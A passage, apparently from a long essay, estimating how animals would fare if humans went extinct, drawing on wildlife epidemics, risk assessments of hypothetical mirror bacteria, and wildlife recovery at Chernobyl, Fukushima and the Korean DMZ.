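| Common cranes, Germany, autumn 2025 | More than 20,000 | Recorded deaths |
| Marine mammals, California, 2026 | 64 | Positive tests |

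Carcass counts are usually too low, because bodies sink, drift away or get eaten, and much of the Antarctic sea ice has not been surveyed since the epidemic began. Several million wild animals may have died, according to a review cited in *Charting the Real Toll of Bird Flu* (Zimmer, 2025).

The same disease caused a much milder outbreak in California. It began in February 2026 among northern elephant seals at Año Nuevo, a state park south of San Francisco, and lasted less than six weeks. According to the UC Davis Institute for Pandemic Insights' *H5 Influenza A Outbreak in Marine Mammals* (2026), 64 of the 233 animals tested were positive: 57 elephant seals, six sea lions and one sea otter. Most of the adult females had already gone to sea, leaving about 1,350 seals on the beach. In mid-March, a researcher told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that deaths were above normal but most of the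 animals looked healthy. If the virus had arrived a month earlier, when the beach was more crowded, many more animals might have died.

### What later counts of seals show

Counts of living animals can reveal deaths that nobody saw. At Península Valdés in Argentina, more than 95% of the elephant seal pups born in 2023 died. On the beaches that had been most crowded, the number of breeding females fell 67%, from 6,938 in 2022 to 2,256 in 2024, according to UC Davis. In the researchers' worst projection, the colony doesn't return to its 2022 size until the mid-22nd century.

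The largest population of southern elephant seals breeds on South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic. Bamford, Fenney and colleagues photographed the island's three biggest breeding beaches from the air before and after avian influenza arrived. They found an average of 47% fewer females in 2024 than in 2022 (*Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Viruses (HPAIV) Associated with Major Southern Elephant Seal Decline*, 2025). In places without the virus, the number usually changes by less than 10% from one year to the next.

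From this they estimated that about 53,000 females were missing across the island. That number is much less certain than the decline, because the three beaches hold about 16% of the island's seals, the last census of the whole island was in 1995, and the virus hit some beaches harder than others. The 47% also gives each beach equal weight, although one is far larger than the other two. Adding up the three beaches gives 9,805 females in 2022 and 5,795 in 2024, a fall of 41%, which would reduce the number missing to about 46,000.

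Some of the missing females may still be alive. Seals mate at the end of the nursing season, so a female that lost her pup in 2023 and left early may not have become pregnant, and would then have had no reason to come ashore to give birth in 2024. Bamford and colleagues think a significant share probably died, but they need counts from later years to find out how many.

Adult deaths matter most for the long-run term in the harm formula. Elephant seals live for many years and have at most one pup a year. Losing one year's pups leaves a gap in a colony's age structure, while losing half the mothers also cuts births by about half in the following years.

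Many other animals have caught the virus and survived. Zimmer reports that researchers found antibodies, which are evidence of past infection, in nearly all the blue-winged teal they tested along the Mississippi and in 60% of bald eagles in the upper Midwest. On Heard Island, surveys found no unusual deaths among albatrosses or the two bird species unique to the islands. Multiplying the number of infected species by the death rate of elephant seal pups would therefore greatly overstate the toll.

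### The frog fungus

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* has damaged biodiversity more than any other known pathogen. It grows in the skin of amphibians, through which they absorb water and salts. A heavy infection upsets the blood's salt balance until the heart stops.

*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele et al., 2019) attributes the decline of at least 501 amphibian species to the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* and a close relative that attacks salamanders. Of these species, 90 are presumed extinct and 124 have declined in number by more than 90%. Only 60 showed signs of recovery.

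The evidence is weaker than such exact numbers suggest. Biologists identified the fungus only in the late 1990s, after many of the frogs had disappeared, so they often had to infer the cause from where and how fast a species declined. Lambert and colleagues responded in 2020 that the data and methods were inadequate, and that the number of affected species was still unknown. Still, few biologists doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species, because researchers have watched whole communities of frogs collapse within months of its arrival.

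Despite that damage, the fungus has done little direct harm to animals other than amphibians. If a human disease could infect as wide a range of mammals, hundreds of mammal species might decline, while most birds, fish and insects would be affected only through the loss of those mammals.

### Diseases shared with people

Ebola is closer to the case of a pathogen lethal to humans, because it kills many of the people it infects and is at least as deadly in gorillas. *Ebola Outbreak Killed 5000 Gorillas* (Bermejo et al., 2006) describes an outbreak at Lossi, in the Republic of Congo, where researchers were already following individual gorillas when the virus arrived in late 2002. Within about four months, 130 of the 143 gorillas they knew had disappeared. In a second wave a year later, 91 of another 95 died. The team found only a few dozen ape carcasses, and the 5,000 in the title is an estimate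 for the whole study area, based on the density of gorillas there and the share that vanished.

*Gorilla susceptibility to Ebola virus* (Caillaud et al., 2006) estimated that 97% of the gorillas living in groups at another site in Congo died, compared with 77% of solitary males. Apes that live in groups have more contact with infected animals. Western gorillas still survive in large numbers elsewhere because the virus never reached much of their range.

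People gave deer the virus that causes COVID-19, though they probably didn't start those gorilla outbreaks. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in free-ranging white-tailed deer in the United States* (Feng et al., 2023) reports finding the virus in about one in ten of 8,830 samples from late 2021 and early 2022. Its genes pointed to at least 109 separate introductions from people, 39 of which led to spread among the deer. Infected deer seldom become visibly ill, so hundreds of thousands of infections could do very little harm.

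Mink fared far worse, mostly because of how people reacted. SARS-CoV-2 spread through crowded fur farms in several countries and killed some of the animals. The Danish government feared that mutated strains would pass back to people, so in November 2020 it ordered the killing of all the country's farmed mink, roughly 15 to 17 million animals, which was far more than the virus had killed.

Governments respond to bird flu in poultry by killing whole flocks once a few birds are infected. If an epidemic threatened to wipe out humanity, people might kill a great many animals suspected of carrying it while they still could. Most of the farmed animals killed would otherwise have died of neglect once their keepers were gone, so culling would change how they died more than how many died. Culling wild animals would add to the total number of deaths.

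### How often people infect animals

Research on diseases that cross between species has mostly focused on the danger to people. In *The evolutionary drivers and correlates of viral host jumps*, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied jumps both from animals to people and from people to animals. They used published virus genomes to reconstruct family trees, then looked for branches where a virus had changed host. Of about 600 jumps involving humans, 64% went from people to animals.

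This result suggests that jumps from people to animals are common, and that a disease spreading through billions of people would have many chances to enter other species. It doesn't show that animals are twice as likely to catch a given human virus as people are to catch a given animal virus, because researchers sequence human viruses far more thoroughly than animal ones, and test pets, farm animals and zoo animals more than wild ones. COVID-19 also accounts for many of the jumps.

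In *Assessing the risk of human-to-wildlife pathogen transmission for conservation and public health*, Fagre and colleagues (2022) report nearly a hundred cases from the literature in which people infected wild animals, including captive ones. More than half involved other primates, as expected from their kinship with humans, though people also watch primates more closely than most wildlife. Almost half occurred in zoos and other captive settings, where people rarely miss a sick animal.

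A human epidemic would threaten different animals at different stages. While people were alive, it would most threaten the animals near them, such as pets, livestock, deer on the edge of towns and apes that tourists visit. Dogs, rats, crows and vultures could then catch the disease from human corpses, just as bald eagles caught bird flu by eating ducks that had died of it. The eagles received enormous doses of the virus and died quickly. Once the last people and their remains were gone, the disease would persist only if it could spread among animals or survive in the environment.

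### Why disease seldom finishes off a species

An infected animal can pass on a disease only if it meets another animal that can still catch it. As animals die or become immune, such meetings become rarer, and the epidemic usually ends before every animal is infected.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the number of others that one sick animal infects at the start of an epidemic. Suppose that every infected animal dies, that the animals mix at random, and that contacts become rarer in proportion as numbers fall. The share *s* of the population that never catches the disease then satisfies

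$$s=e^{-R_0(1-s)}.$$

If *R*<sub>0</sub> is 2, about 20% of the animals escape infection. If it is 4, about 2% do, and if it is 10, about five in every 100,000 do. A species with millions of members could therefore survive a disease that killed every animal it infected, although a species with few members might not.

If each animal meets as many others as before when the population shrinks, the epidemic in this model continues until none are left. Elephant seals still crowd onto beaches to breed when there are fewer of them, and gorillas still live in groups. Biologists once feared that disease would wipe out Tasmanian devils, which spread a contagious facial cancer by biting each other, and some models predicted local extinctions within 10 to 15 years. The population fell from about 53,000 in 1996 to about 17,000 in 2020, but the devils have survived even in the places where the disease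 has been present longest.

Part of the explanation may be that resistance spreads. Animals with genes that help them survive an infection leave more offspring than the rest. The best-known example is myxomatosis, a viral disease that spread through Australia's rabbits from 1950 and at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. A test strain that had killed 90% of rabbits from one area killed only 26% of rabbits from the same area after seven epidemics. The virus had also become milder, because rabbits infected with milder strains lived longer and had more time to pass them on.

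Distance also protects animals, as it did the gorillas that Ebola never reached. These limits help explain why disease played a part in only 3.7% of known extinctions since 1500, a figure from ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins.

That percentage may be out of date, though. A similar estimate in *Evidence for the Role of Infectious Disease in Species Extinction and Endangerment* (Smith et al., 2006) covered 833 extinct plant and animal species, and 3.7% of 833 is only 31. Chytrid is presumed to have wiped out 90 amphibian species, almost three times as many. If none of them was already in the count, adding them would raise the share to about 13%.

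### When the limits fail

Disease is much more likely to drive a species extinct if a second host can carry it without dying. If that host is common, it keeps the disease going even if the vulnerable species dwindles, so the survivors are as likely to catch it as before. In south-eastern Australia, the common eastern froglet carries heavy chytrid infections with little harm, and passes the fungus to the endangered northern corroboree frog.

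A disease from another species probably also killed off two species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Ships brought black rats there in 1899, and both native species vanished within about ten years. DNA from museum specimens shows that the native rats had a blood parasite when they declined, but not before the black rats arrived.

A pathogen that survives outside the body can have a similar effect, because animals can catch it without contact with a sick animal. Bird flu virus can remain infectious for up to 200 days in cool water with little salt, according to Ashley and colleagues. Chytrid can live in ponds for weeks after the frogs have gone.

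Even a short outbreak endangers a very small population. In 2023, bird flu killed 21 of the roughly 100 California condors in Arizona and Utah in three weeks, when fewer than 350 lived in the wild. Only about 1,560 Hawaiian monk seals exist, and losing a few hundred could threaten the species. People vaccinated many of the surviving condors after the outbreak. After a human extinction, nobody would vaccinate condors or breed them in captivity to replace the dead.

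Nobody has observed an engineered agent causing an epidemic among wild animals, so it is harder to judge whether these limits would apply to one. Falling contact rates would limit any agent that had to pass from one animal to another. The spread of resistance is less certain, because it requires some animals to survive infection, and an agent unlike anything in nature, such as mirror bacteria, might leave too few survivors. On the other hand, an engineered agent might infect fewer species than bird flu does.

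### After predators, scavengers and grazers die

Deaths from a disease also affect species that never catch it, and can help some of them. Mange, a skin disease caused by mites, killed a large share of Sweden's red foxes in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Hares and grouse became more common, then declined again as the foxes recovered. A disease that mainly killed predators could therefore increase the total number of animals for a while, although many of the extra prey would die later of hunger or other diseases.

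Predators suffer when a disease kills their prey. Zipkin and colleagues (2020), in *Tropical snake diversity collapses after widespread amphibian loss*, compared surveys of a Panamanian forest from before and after the chytrid fungus killed many of its frogs. They recorded 30 snake species before and 21 after, with similar search effort. Some of the missing species may have still been there but too rare to find. The fungus doesn't kill snakes, so those that did disappear probably ran short of food.

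A mass death gives scavengers plenty to eat but may also infect them. Ashley and colleagues list foxes, vultures, gulls, bald eagles and polar bears among the animals that feed on seals and might catch bird flu from them. In Antarctica, the virus has killed many skuas, seabirds that hunt and scavenge. One of the researchers who found the dead skuas warned that carcasses might now lie around longer and infect other animals.

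The clearest evidence of what happens when grazers are lost comes from the recovery of wildebeest in the Serengeti, in East Africa. Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, had suppressed their numbers for decades. Vaccinating cattle around the plains eliminated the disease from the wildebeest as well by the early 1960s, which showed that the cattle had been the source. The herd grew from about 250,000 in 1961 to about 1.3 million by the late 1970s. The wildebeest ate grass that would otherwise have dried out and burned, so fires became less extensive and more young trees survived. A disease that killed the herd today would probably reverse these changes, leading to more fires and leaving fewer trees for the birds and insects that live in them.

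## Risk assessments of mirror bacteria

Ebola, bird flu and the frog fungus each infect only animals whose bodies suit them, so most kinds of animal are safe from any one of them. Mirror bacteria might not have this limit. They are hypothetical, so the evidence comes from risk assessments, in which experts reason from what they know about molecules, immune systems and ordinary bacteria.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

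Many molecules can exist in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. The two versions contain the same atoms in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Known life relies almost entirely on one version of each molecule. The amino acids that make up its proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed.

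Mirror DNA could store information as well as ordinary DNA, and a mirror enzyme would work normally on mirror molecules. Problems arise when molecules of opposite handedness have to fit together. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares the mismatch to putting a left glove on a right hand.

In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would be reversed. Ordinary bacteria can't evolve into mirror bacteria, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once and evolution proceeds in small steps. Someone would have to make one. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, partly as possible medicines. These can't reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) doesn't treat them as a focus of concern.

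### The 2024 warning

Some scientists once hoped that mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined it as a closed system that would not affect other organisms. A group of scientists had already warned in 1992 that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

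In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists published a much more detailed warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). It summarised a 299-page technical report and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had long hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had initially doubted that the risks were serious.

Their argument starts with the immune system. Animals detect bacteria largely through receptors that bind to particular bacterial molecules. Nearly all of these molecules are chiral, so the mirror versions might not bind, and the body might not react. Vertebrates can also make antibodies, but to make most of them, immune cells must first cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells. The enzymes that do the cutting have the wrong shape for mirror proteins.

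Bacteria constantly enter animals' bodies through small wounds and the linings of the gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. If it failed to kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply until their sheer number damaged the organs. They wouldn't need toxins or any adaptation to a particular host.

Outside the body, bacteria die most often from infection by viruses called phages, according to Cooper and Sweere (2026) in *Microbial Primer*. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to copy the phage's genes, but a mirror bacterium's machinery couldn't read them. Single-celled predators might struggle to find or digest mirror bacteria. Most of the antibiotics that microbes use against one another would probably fail too.

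Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species". They didn't estimate how large a fraction, or how likely this was.

### What researchers have tested

Experiments support only some of these steps, and all of them used mirror molecules rather than mirror cells.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mirror proteins are hard to cut up and don't reliably trigger antibodies | Experiments |
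| Mirror DNA lasts longer in the environment | Experiment: detectable in pond water after a year, compared with a day for ordinary DNA |
| Phages could not multiply in mirror bacteria | Inference from how phages reproduce |
| Immune systems would fail to stop a whole mirror bacterium | Inference, disputed |
| Mirror bacteria would escape most microbial predators | Inference, disputed |
| Mirror bacteria would spread through soil and water | Inference, disputed |
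| Invertebrates and plants would be vulnerable too | Inference from immune systems that biologists know less well |

To judge how deadly an infection might be, Cooper and Sweere look at people with inherited immune disorders. One disorder disables many of the receptors that detect bacteria, and another prevents cells from displaying pieces of protein. Each kills at least 40% of patients despite treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably get past both defences. But these patients encounter ordinary bacteria, which have plenty of food and working toxins. Mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly, so the comparison could overstate the danger. (Cooper and Sweere both helped to write the 2024 technical report, so their primer isn't an independent check on it.)

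Reasoning from mechanism can be applied to a disease that doesn't exist yet, unlike counts of seal deaths, but it can be wrong. The receptor comparison for COVID-19 used this kind of reasoning to rate the weasel family as unlikely hosts, but farmed mink, which belong to that family, later fell ill. Testing predictions about mirror bacteria in the same way would require making the organism.

Mistakes about mirror bacteria would also affect many species at once, because the argument that these bacteria are dangerous depends on a weakness that nearly all animals may share. Bird flu kills elephant seals but often spares ducks, so an error about one species is little guide to errors about others. Suppose that each of 100 species has a 30% chance of being vulnerable. If the chances are independent, about 30 species will be vulnerable, give or take five. If they all depend on the same unknown fact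 about immunity, there is a 30% chance that every species is vulnerable and a 70% chance that none is. The average is 30 in both cases, but in the second the actual number can't be 30. The truth is probably between these two cases, since immune systems differ.

### Infection across the animal kingdom

Mammals, birds, fish, insects and worms all have left-handed proteins. If the argument is right, how closely an animal is related to humans would no longer be a good predictor of the danger it faces. A disease that infected insects and other invertebrates could kill far more individuals than one confined to mammals, even if it killed a smaller share of each species.

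The risk to insects is especially uncertain. They don't make antibodies, so a failure of antibody production would affect them less. They rely heavily on antimicrobial peptides, small molecules that often damage bacteria through electric charge rather than a precise fit, so these peptides might also work against mirror bacteria. But insects produce many of them only after their receptors detect pieces of bacterial cell wall, and the receptors might not bind to mirror versions. An insect might therefore fail to produce peptides that could have protected it.

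Some animals would have protection that doesn't depend on immunity, because cold, drought and acidity would limit mirror bacteria as much as ordinary ones. Bacteria that grow well in a warm body often grow poorly near freezing, so fish in polar seas and animals in the deep ocean might escape infection, at least until the bacteria adapted.

It isn't clear how much the animals would suffer. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), unchecked growth of the bacteria in the blood could produce a state like sepsis, the organ failure that sometimes follows severe infection. In ordinary infections, though, the immune response causes much of the fever and discomfort. If that response were weak, an animal might feel little until its organs began to fail, or it might decline slowly over weeks. The weight *w* in the harm formula could therefore be higher or lower than for bird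 flu.

### From plants to everything that eats them

Mirror bacteria could also kill animals they never infected, by killing plants. Plants have no antibodies and detect microbes with receptors that depend on the shape of molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. Their roots also grow in soil full of bacteria. If many plants died, herbivores would go hungry, followed by their predators. Insects that feed on only one kind of plant would disappear with it, while those with a broader diet might switch to whatever survived.

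Deaths from infection and deaths from hunger would partly overlap. If infection kills 30 of 100 deer and plant disease leaves enough food for 50, then 20 of the 70 survivors starve, and the toll is 50%. Multiplying the survival rates would give a toll of 65%, which is too high because the deer that die of infection no longer eat. If infection killed 60 deer, the other 40 would have enough food, and the toll would be 60%. In this simple case, the toll is the larger of the two losses. It would be higher if hunger made the deer easier to infect.

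Cooper and Sweere write that mirror bacteria might also displace microbes that recycle nutrients in soil and water. Plants could then grow poorly even where they resisted infection. The technical report, quoted by Hanks in the online magazine The Debrief, also warns about the loss of "keystone species", on which many others depend. One example is a tree that feeds and shelters hundreds of kinds of insect. David Relman, an immunologist at Stanford University and one of the 38 authors, spoke in 2025 of possible "widespread extinctions and major changes to habitats and food chains", according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

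### Doubts and replies

One main objection is that mirror bacteria would starve or lose out to ordinary ones, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. An unsigned presentation published by the National Academies includes an experiment in which an ordinary bacterium grew far worse on mirror nutrients. The presenter called this example extreme but saw a large disadvantage in general. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling in which natural organisms outcompete mirror ones in the wild.

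Cooper and Sweere accept that growth would be slower, but reply that some nutrients have no handedness and that slow growth may be enough if few of the bacteria die. An invented example shows how sensitive the outcome is to the number of deaths. Suppose that for every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond, 100 new ones appear each day and 100 die, 80 of them because of phages and predators. If only 30 mirror bacteria appear for every 100 alive and only 20 die, the population grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. If predators eat another 20, the population shrinks by 10% a day. Competition for food could also make it shrink, though competition would matter less in an animal's blood, where few other bacteria live.

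Whether microbial predators would eat and digest mirror bacteria is therefore very important, and disputed. According to the National Academies presentation, many of these predators eat indiscriminately. Ciliates, for example, sweep water into a funnel and swallow what it contains. Some of their enzymes for breaking down bacterial cell walls already handle both left- and right-handed amino acids. Cooper and Sweere doubt that predators could digest the rest of a mirror cell. Experiments that feed mirror molecules to predators could narrow this disagreement without creating a mirror organism.

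Critics also expect more from the immune system. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, which no receptor evolved to recognise, and attack what they swallow with chemicals that work regardless of shape. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) cite a vaccine made from the anthrax bacterium's coat, which contains right-handed amino acids. The vaccine produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacterium. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that mammals are not completely defenceless, but say they wouldn't want to rely on this response alone.

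Zhu (2025), a chemist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, adds that the sugar chains on bacteria are less uniform in handedness than proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than the isolated molecules used in experiments. David Perrin, another chemist, thought the *Science* article overstated the danger but found the technical report more balanced.

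Mirror microbes may also already exist. Most microbes don't grow in laboratory cultures, and Imperiale and Casadevall suggest that some of them might have the opposite handedness. If so, other life evidently copes with them. Nobody has found any such microbe, so the possibility is a reason to search for them, but not to worry less about mirror bacteria.

The critics have shown that several steps in the warning could fail and that some can be tested, but not that animals would be safe. The National Academies presentation puts the probability of catastrophe "much lower than has been argued", but neither it nor the warning gives a figure.

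### How far away it is, and what followed

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. Cooper and Sweere think it could arrive within the next few decades, while Zhu regards it as well beyond present science. Attendees at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) agreed that building even an artificial cell of ordinary handedness remains a major technical challenge.

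The warning has mostly led to recommendations rather than laws:

- A British expert roundtable, summarised in *Mirror life* (2025), asked regulators to distinguish mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*.
- Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that the risks would not be severe.
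- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a 2026 brief, called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible.

Zhu considers it premature to restrict basic research and prefers rules that change as knowledge grows, but agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment. Imperiale and Casadevall support work on mirror molecules but conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. The dispute is therefore more about how dangerous a mirror organism would be and which research to restrict now than about whether to release one. The signatories writing for Think Global Health acknowledge that voluntary restraint offers little protection against someone who wants to cause harm.

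### Between a disease and a ruined environment

Mirror bacteria would kill by infection, like a cross-species pathogen. But if they could live in soil and water, they would also make the environment dangerous, as extreme heating would. They therefore belong partly to the route of deliberate ecosystem disruption.

To protect themselves from mirror bacteria, people could filter their air and water and take the few antibiotics that should still work. Wild animals could do neither, so if mirror bacteria alone killed every human, they would probably have killed most of the vulnerable wild mammals first. An ordinary disease that killed every human would not necessarily do this.

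Infection also might not decline as animals became scarce, since they could catch mirror bacteria from a puddle. Even a low yearly risk of death could then wipe out animals that breed slowly. An elephant population can grow by at most about 7% a year. If infection killed an extra 10% of the elephants every year, their number would fall by almost 4% a year, and a population of 10,000 would shrink to one in about 245 years. Mice can multiply several times over in a year, so the same risk would barely reduce their numbers.

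Unlike soot or industrial gases, bacteria reproduce. Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria would be practically impossible to remove once established, and WHO doubts that anyone could protect all the affected species. A permanent loss of 5% of a population would, after 180 years, add up to more lost animal-years than a ten-year winter that cut the population by 90%.

The loss might not be permanent, because other life would evolve too. Animals might evolve resistance, as Australia's rabbits did to myxomatosis, and microbial predators might become better at digesting mirror cells. Cooper and Sweere think predators could feasibly adapt, but that phages are highly unlikely to, because they would have to reverse their own molecules. They also expect predators to adapt slowly at first, because digesting mirror bacteria would give them little advantage until the bacteria were common. By then,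 some slow-breeding animals might already be extinct.

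## Places that people have left

The closest evidence on quiet targeted extinction comes from places that people have left for other reasons. It covers a few weeks during the 2020 lockdowns, about a decade around Fukushima in Japan, almost four decades around Chernobyl, and seven decades in the strip between North and South Korea.

### The first weeks

*Behavioral responses of terrestrial mammals to COVID-19 lockdowns* (Tucker, Schipper and colleagues, 2023) used GPS collar data to compare the movements of 2,300 mammals from 43 species during the lockdowns of early 2020 with movements in the same weeks of 2019. On average, the distance they covered in ten days and their distance from roads did not change. Under the strictest lockdowns, however, the longest ten-day journeys grew by 73%, perhaps because empty roads were easier to cross. Under milder lockdowns, these journeys became shorter,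 possibly because people crowded into parks and woods.

In heavily developed areas, the animals were 36% closer to roads. *Understanding mammal avoidance of human settlements*, which followed 586 animals, found a similar change around buildings in these areas, but no such change in the same weeks of other years.

Some animals do better with people around. Ground squirrels became more fearful during the lockdowns, according to *Human presence shifts the landscape of fear for a free‐living mammal*, presumably because people had been keeping predators away. The title of a camera study on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, *Mammals tolerate harmless human presence*, suggests that people who do no harm have little effect on mammals. If so, animals would benefit more from the end of hunting and land clearance than from the absence of people itself.

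A few weeks is too short for births to change a population much. The lockdown studies suggest that some mammals would start using roads and towns almost at once, but they don't show how many mammals there would be later.

### The first decade

In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and the Japanese government ordered 164,845 people to leave. The evacuated area was about 1,150 km², according to *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar*.

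Several years later, researchers placed cameras at 106 sites for 120 days, in areas closed to people, areas with restricted access and areas where people still lived. Savannah River Ecology Laboratory's *Study shows animal life thriving around Fukushima* reports more than 267,000 wildlife photos of over 20 species. Wild boar appeared in about 26,000 photos from the closed area, 13,000 from the restricted area and 7,000 from the inhabited one. Boar numbers probably rose, although these aren't counts of animals, since one boar can pass a camera many times, and nobody had counted the wildlife there before the accident.

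Raccoons, martens and macaques also appeared more often where people were absent or restricted. The Japanese serow, a goat-like animal, was most common near people, perhaps because it was avoiding the boar. Human activity, altitude and habitat explained the differences better than radiation did. But The Wildlife Society mentions an earlier study that found steep declines in some bird species shortly after the disaster.

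The abandoned rice paddies soon dried out and filled with wild plants, according to *Scale‐Dependent Attraction of Invasive Raccoons to Bait Sites*. This drying harms animals that need shallow water. Farmers have been turning wetlands into paddies for over 2,000 years, and *Impact on Plankton Communities Following Abandonment of Rice Cultivation and Biotope Creation* notes that a wide range of water life now depends on the paddies. *Positive and negative effects of land abandonment on butterfly communities* found that some Japanese butterflies gain when farming stops and others lose.

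### Almost four decades at Chernobyl

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet authorities permanently moved 116,000 people out of a 4,200 km² zone in what are now Ukraine and Belarus. Deryabina, Kuchmel and colleagues (2015) report in *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl* that helicopter surveys showed elk, roe deer and wild boar increasing in the zone from one to ten years after the accident. In later surveys, elk, deer and boar were about as abundant there as in four uncontaminated nature reserves, and wolves were more than seven times as abundant. Elk and boar were declining elsewhere in the former Soviet Union while they increased in the zone, according to *At site of world's worst nuclear disaster, the animals have returned* (2015), so a regional recovery can't explain the increase.

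A newer study, *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* (Kudrenko, Bischof and colleagues, 2026), compares the Ukrainian part of the zone with smaller reserves and unprotected land, using cameras set up at 174 sites in 2020 and 2021. People appeared in 20 of the 19,832 photos from the zone, but in about a third of those from elsewhere. The cameras in the zone recorded 13 species of wild mammal, including wolves, lynx and brown bears. A longer list is to be expected there because half of the sites were in the zone, but the researchers also estimated the probability that each species used a given site, allowing for animals the cameras missed. For lynx, this was 0.74 in the zone and 0.19 in the two reserves where it was lowest. The cameras photographed lynx at only nine of the 174 sites, so these estimates depend heavily on the statistical model.

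Unprotected land had about as many mammal species as the small reserves next to it. According to idw's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion* (2026), the researchers think the reserves may be too small for species that roam widely.

Biologists disagree about whether radiation has reduced animal numbers in the Chernobyl exclusion zone. Deryabina and colleagues found no sign of it in mammals, but Beaugelin-Seiller, Garnier-Laplace and colleagues (2020), in *Dose reconstruction supports the interpretation of decreased abundance of mammals*, found fewer mammals where radiation doses were higher. They used a February 2009 count of tracks in the snow, which covered 12 species at 161 sites in or near the zone, and estimated the dose that each species would absorb at each site. The result held after they allowed for vegetation and the time since the last snowfall.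 There were too few tracks to analyse each species separately.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one compares the whole zone with other places and the other mainly compares more and less contaminated spots. Suppose that the end of hunting and farming doubled the number of deer everywhere in the zone, but radiation then reduced their number by 40% in half of it. The zone would still have 1.6 times as many deer as before. The choice of comparison doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though, and *Unusual evolution of tree frog populations in the Chernobyl exclusion zone* says there is still no consensus.

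Animals in large populations may also be unhealthy. *Signatures of Radiation‐Induced Stress and Putative Selection on Immune Targets*, a study of Chernobyl's wolves, found altered white blood cells and gene activity that varied with each wolf's measured radiation dose. The gene activity results come from only nine wolves, as Tuech, Guillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Chornobyl Dogs*.

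### Seventy years between the Koreas

The Korean demilitarised zone has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. It is about 250 km long and 4 km wide, and full of land mines. Google Arts & Culture's *Animals Living in the DMZ* lists 6,168 species, including plants, in the zone and its surroundings. Scientific American's *South Korea Seeks to Protect Endangered Species in Demilitarized Zone* reports an older official count of 2,716. The newer figure is probably higher because people searched more and over a wider area, not because thousands of new species arrived.

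In *Wildlife and Habitat Conservation of the Demilitarized Zone*, Won lists 52 of Korea's 82 mammal species and 201 of its 450 bird species in the zone. *‘Landmines have become the greatest protectors’* reports that more than a third of South Korea's threatened species live there.

Such lists give very little information about population sizes, and the evidence comes largely from outside the zone. According to Asia Society's *Korea's DMZ Offers a Safe Haven for Diverse Wildlife, For Now*, researchers from the institute that has done much of the work cannot enter the zone and rely on a restricted buffer area next to it. People are active in that area too. In NPR's *In Korean DMZ, Wildlife Thrives. Some Conservationists Worry Peace Could Disrupt It* (2019), the institute's director counts birds within earshot of gunfire from military drills. The Korean zone is therefore good evidence that rare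 animals can survive for decades on a narrow strip that people avoid, but it doesn't reliably show how much their numbers grow.

### From an empty zone to an empty planet

These places are small, so many of their animals live close to people. If the Chernobyl zone were a circle, about 47% of it would lie within 10 km of the edge. The closed area at Fukushima had shrunk to about 371 km² by 2017, according to *Increased abundance of a common scavenger affects allocation of carrion*. If that area were a circle, 99% of it would lie within 10 km of the edge. Every point in the Korean zone is within about 2 km of an edge. A wolf that leaves one of these places may meet hunters, traffic and farms. If humans were extinct, more wolves would presumably survive, so large animals would probably become more common eventually than they are in abandoned places now.

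Wildlife in the Chernobyl zone recovered faster than it could have through breeding alone, because wolves, lynx and bears could walk in from nearby forests. Many farming regions have no such animals nearby. Wolves could not walk to Britain, for example, even if no people lived there.

People have also done a good deal to help at Chernobyl. They released 23 Przewalski's horses, a rare wild horse from Central Asia, in 1998 and 1999, and about 120 lived there by 2021. Guards keep hunters out, and crews fight forest fires. Staff kept the three undamaged reactors running, the last of them until 2000. Soviet officials also had most of the cattle moved out or slaughtered.

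Mammals in the Chernobyl exclusion zone became less active, especially at night, during the Russian occupation of 2022, according to Hughes-Castleberry (2026), in *Wildlife inside Chernobyl exclusion zone acted differently during Russia's invasion*.

Any sudden human extinction would harm animals, because nobody would be left to move livestock, put out fires or shut down reactors.

### Animals behind doors and fences

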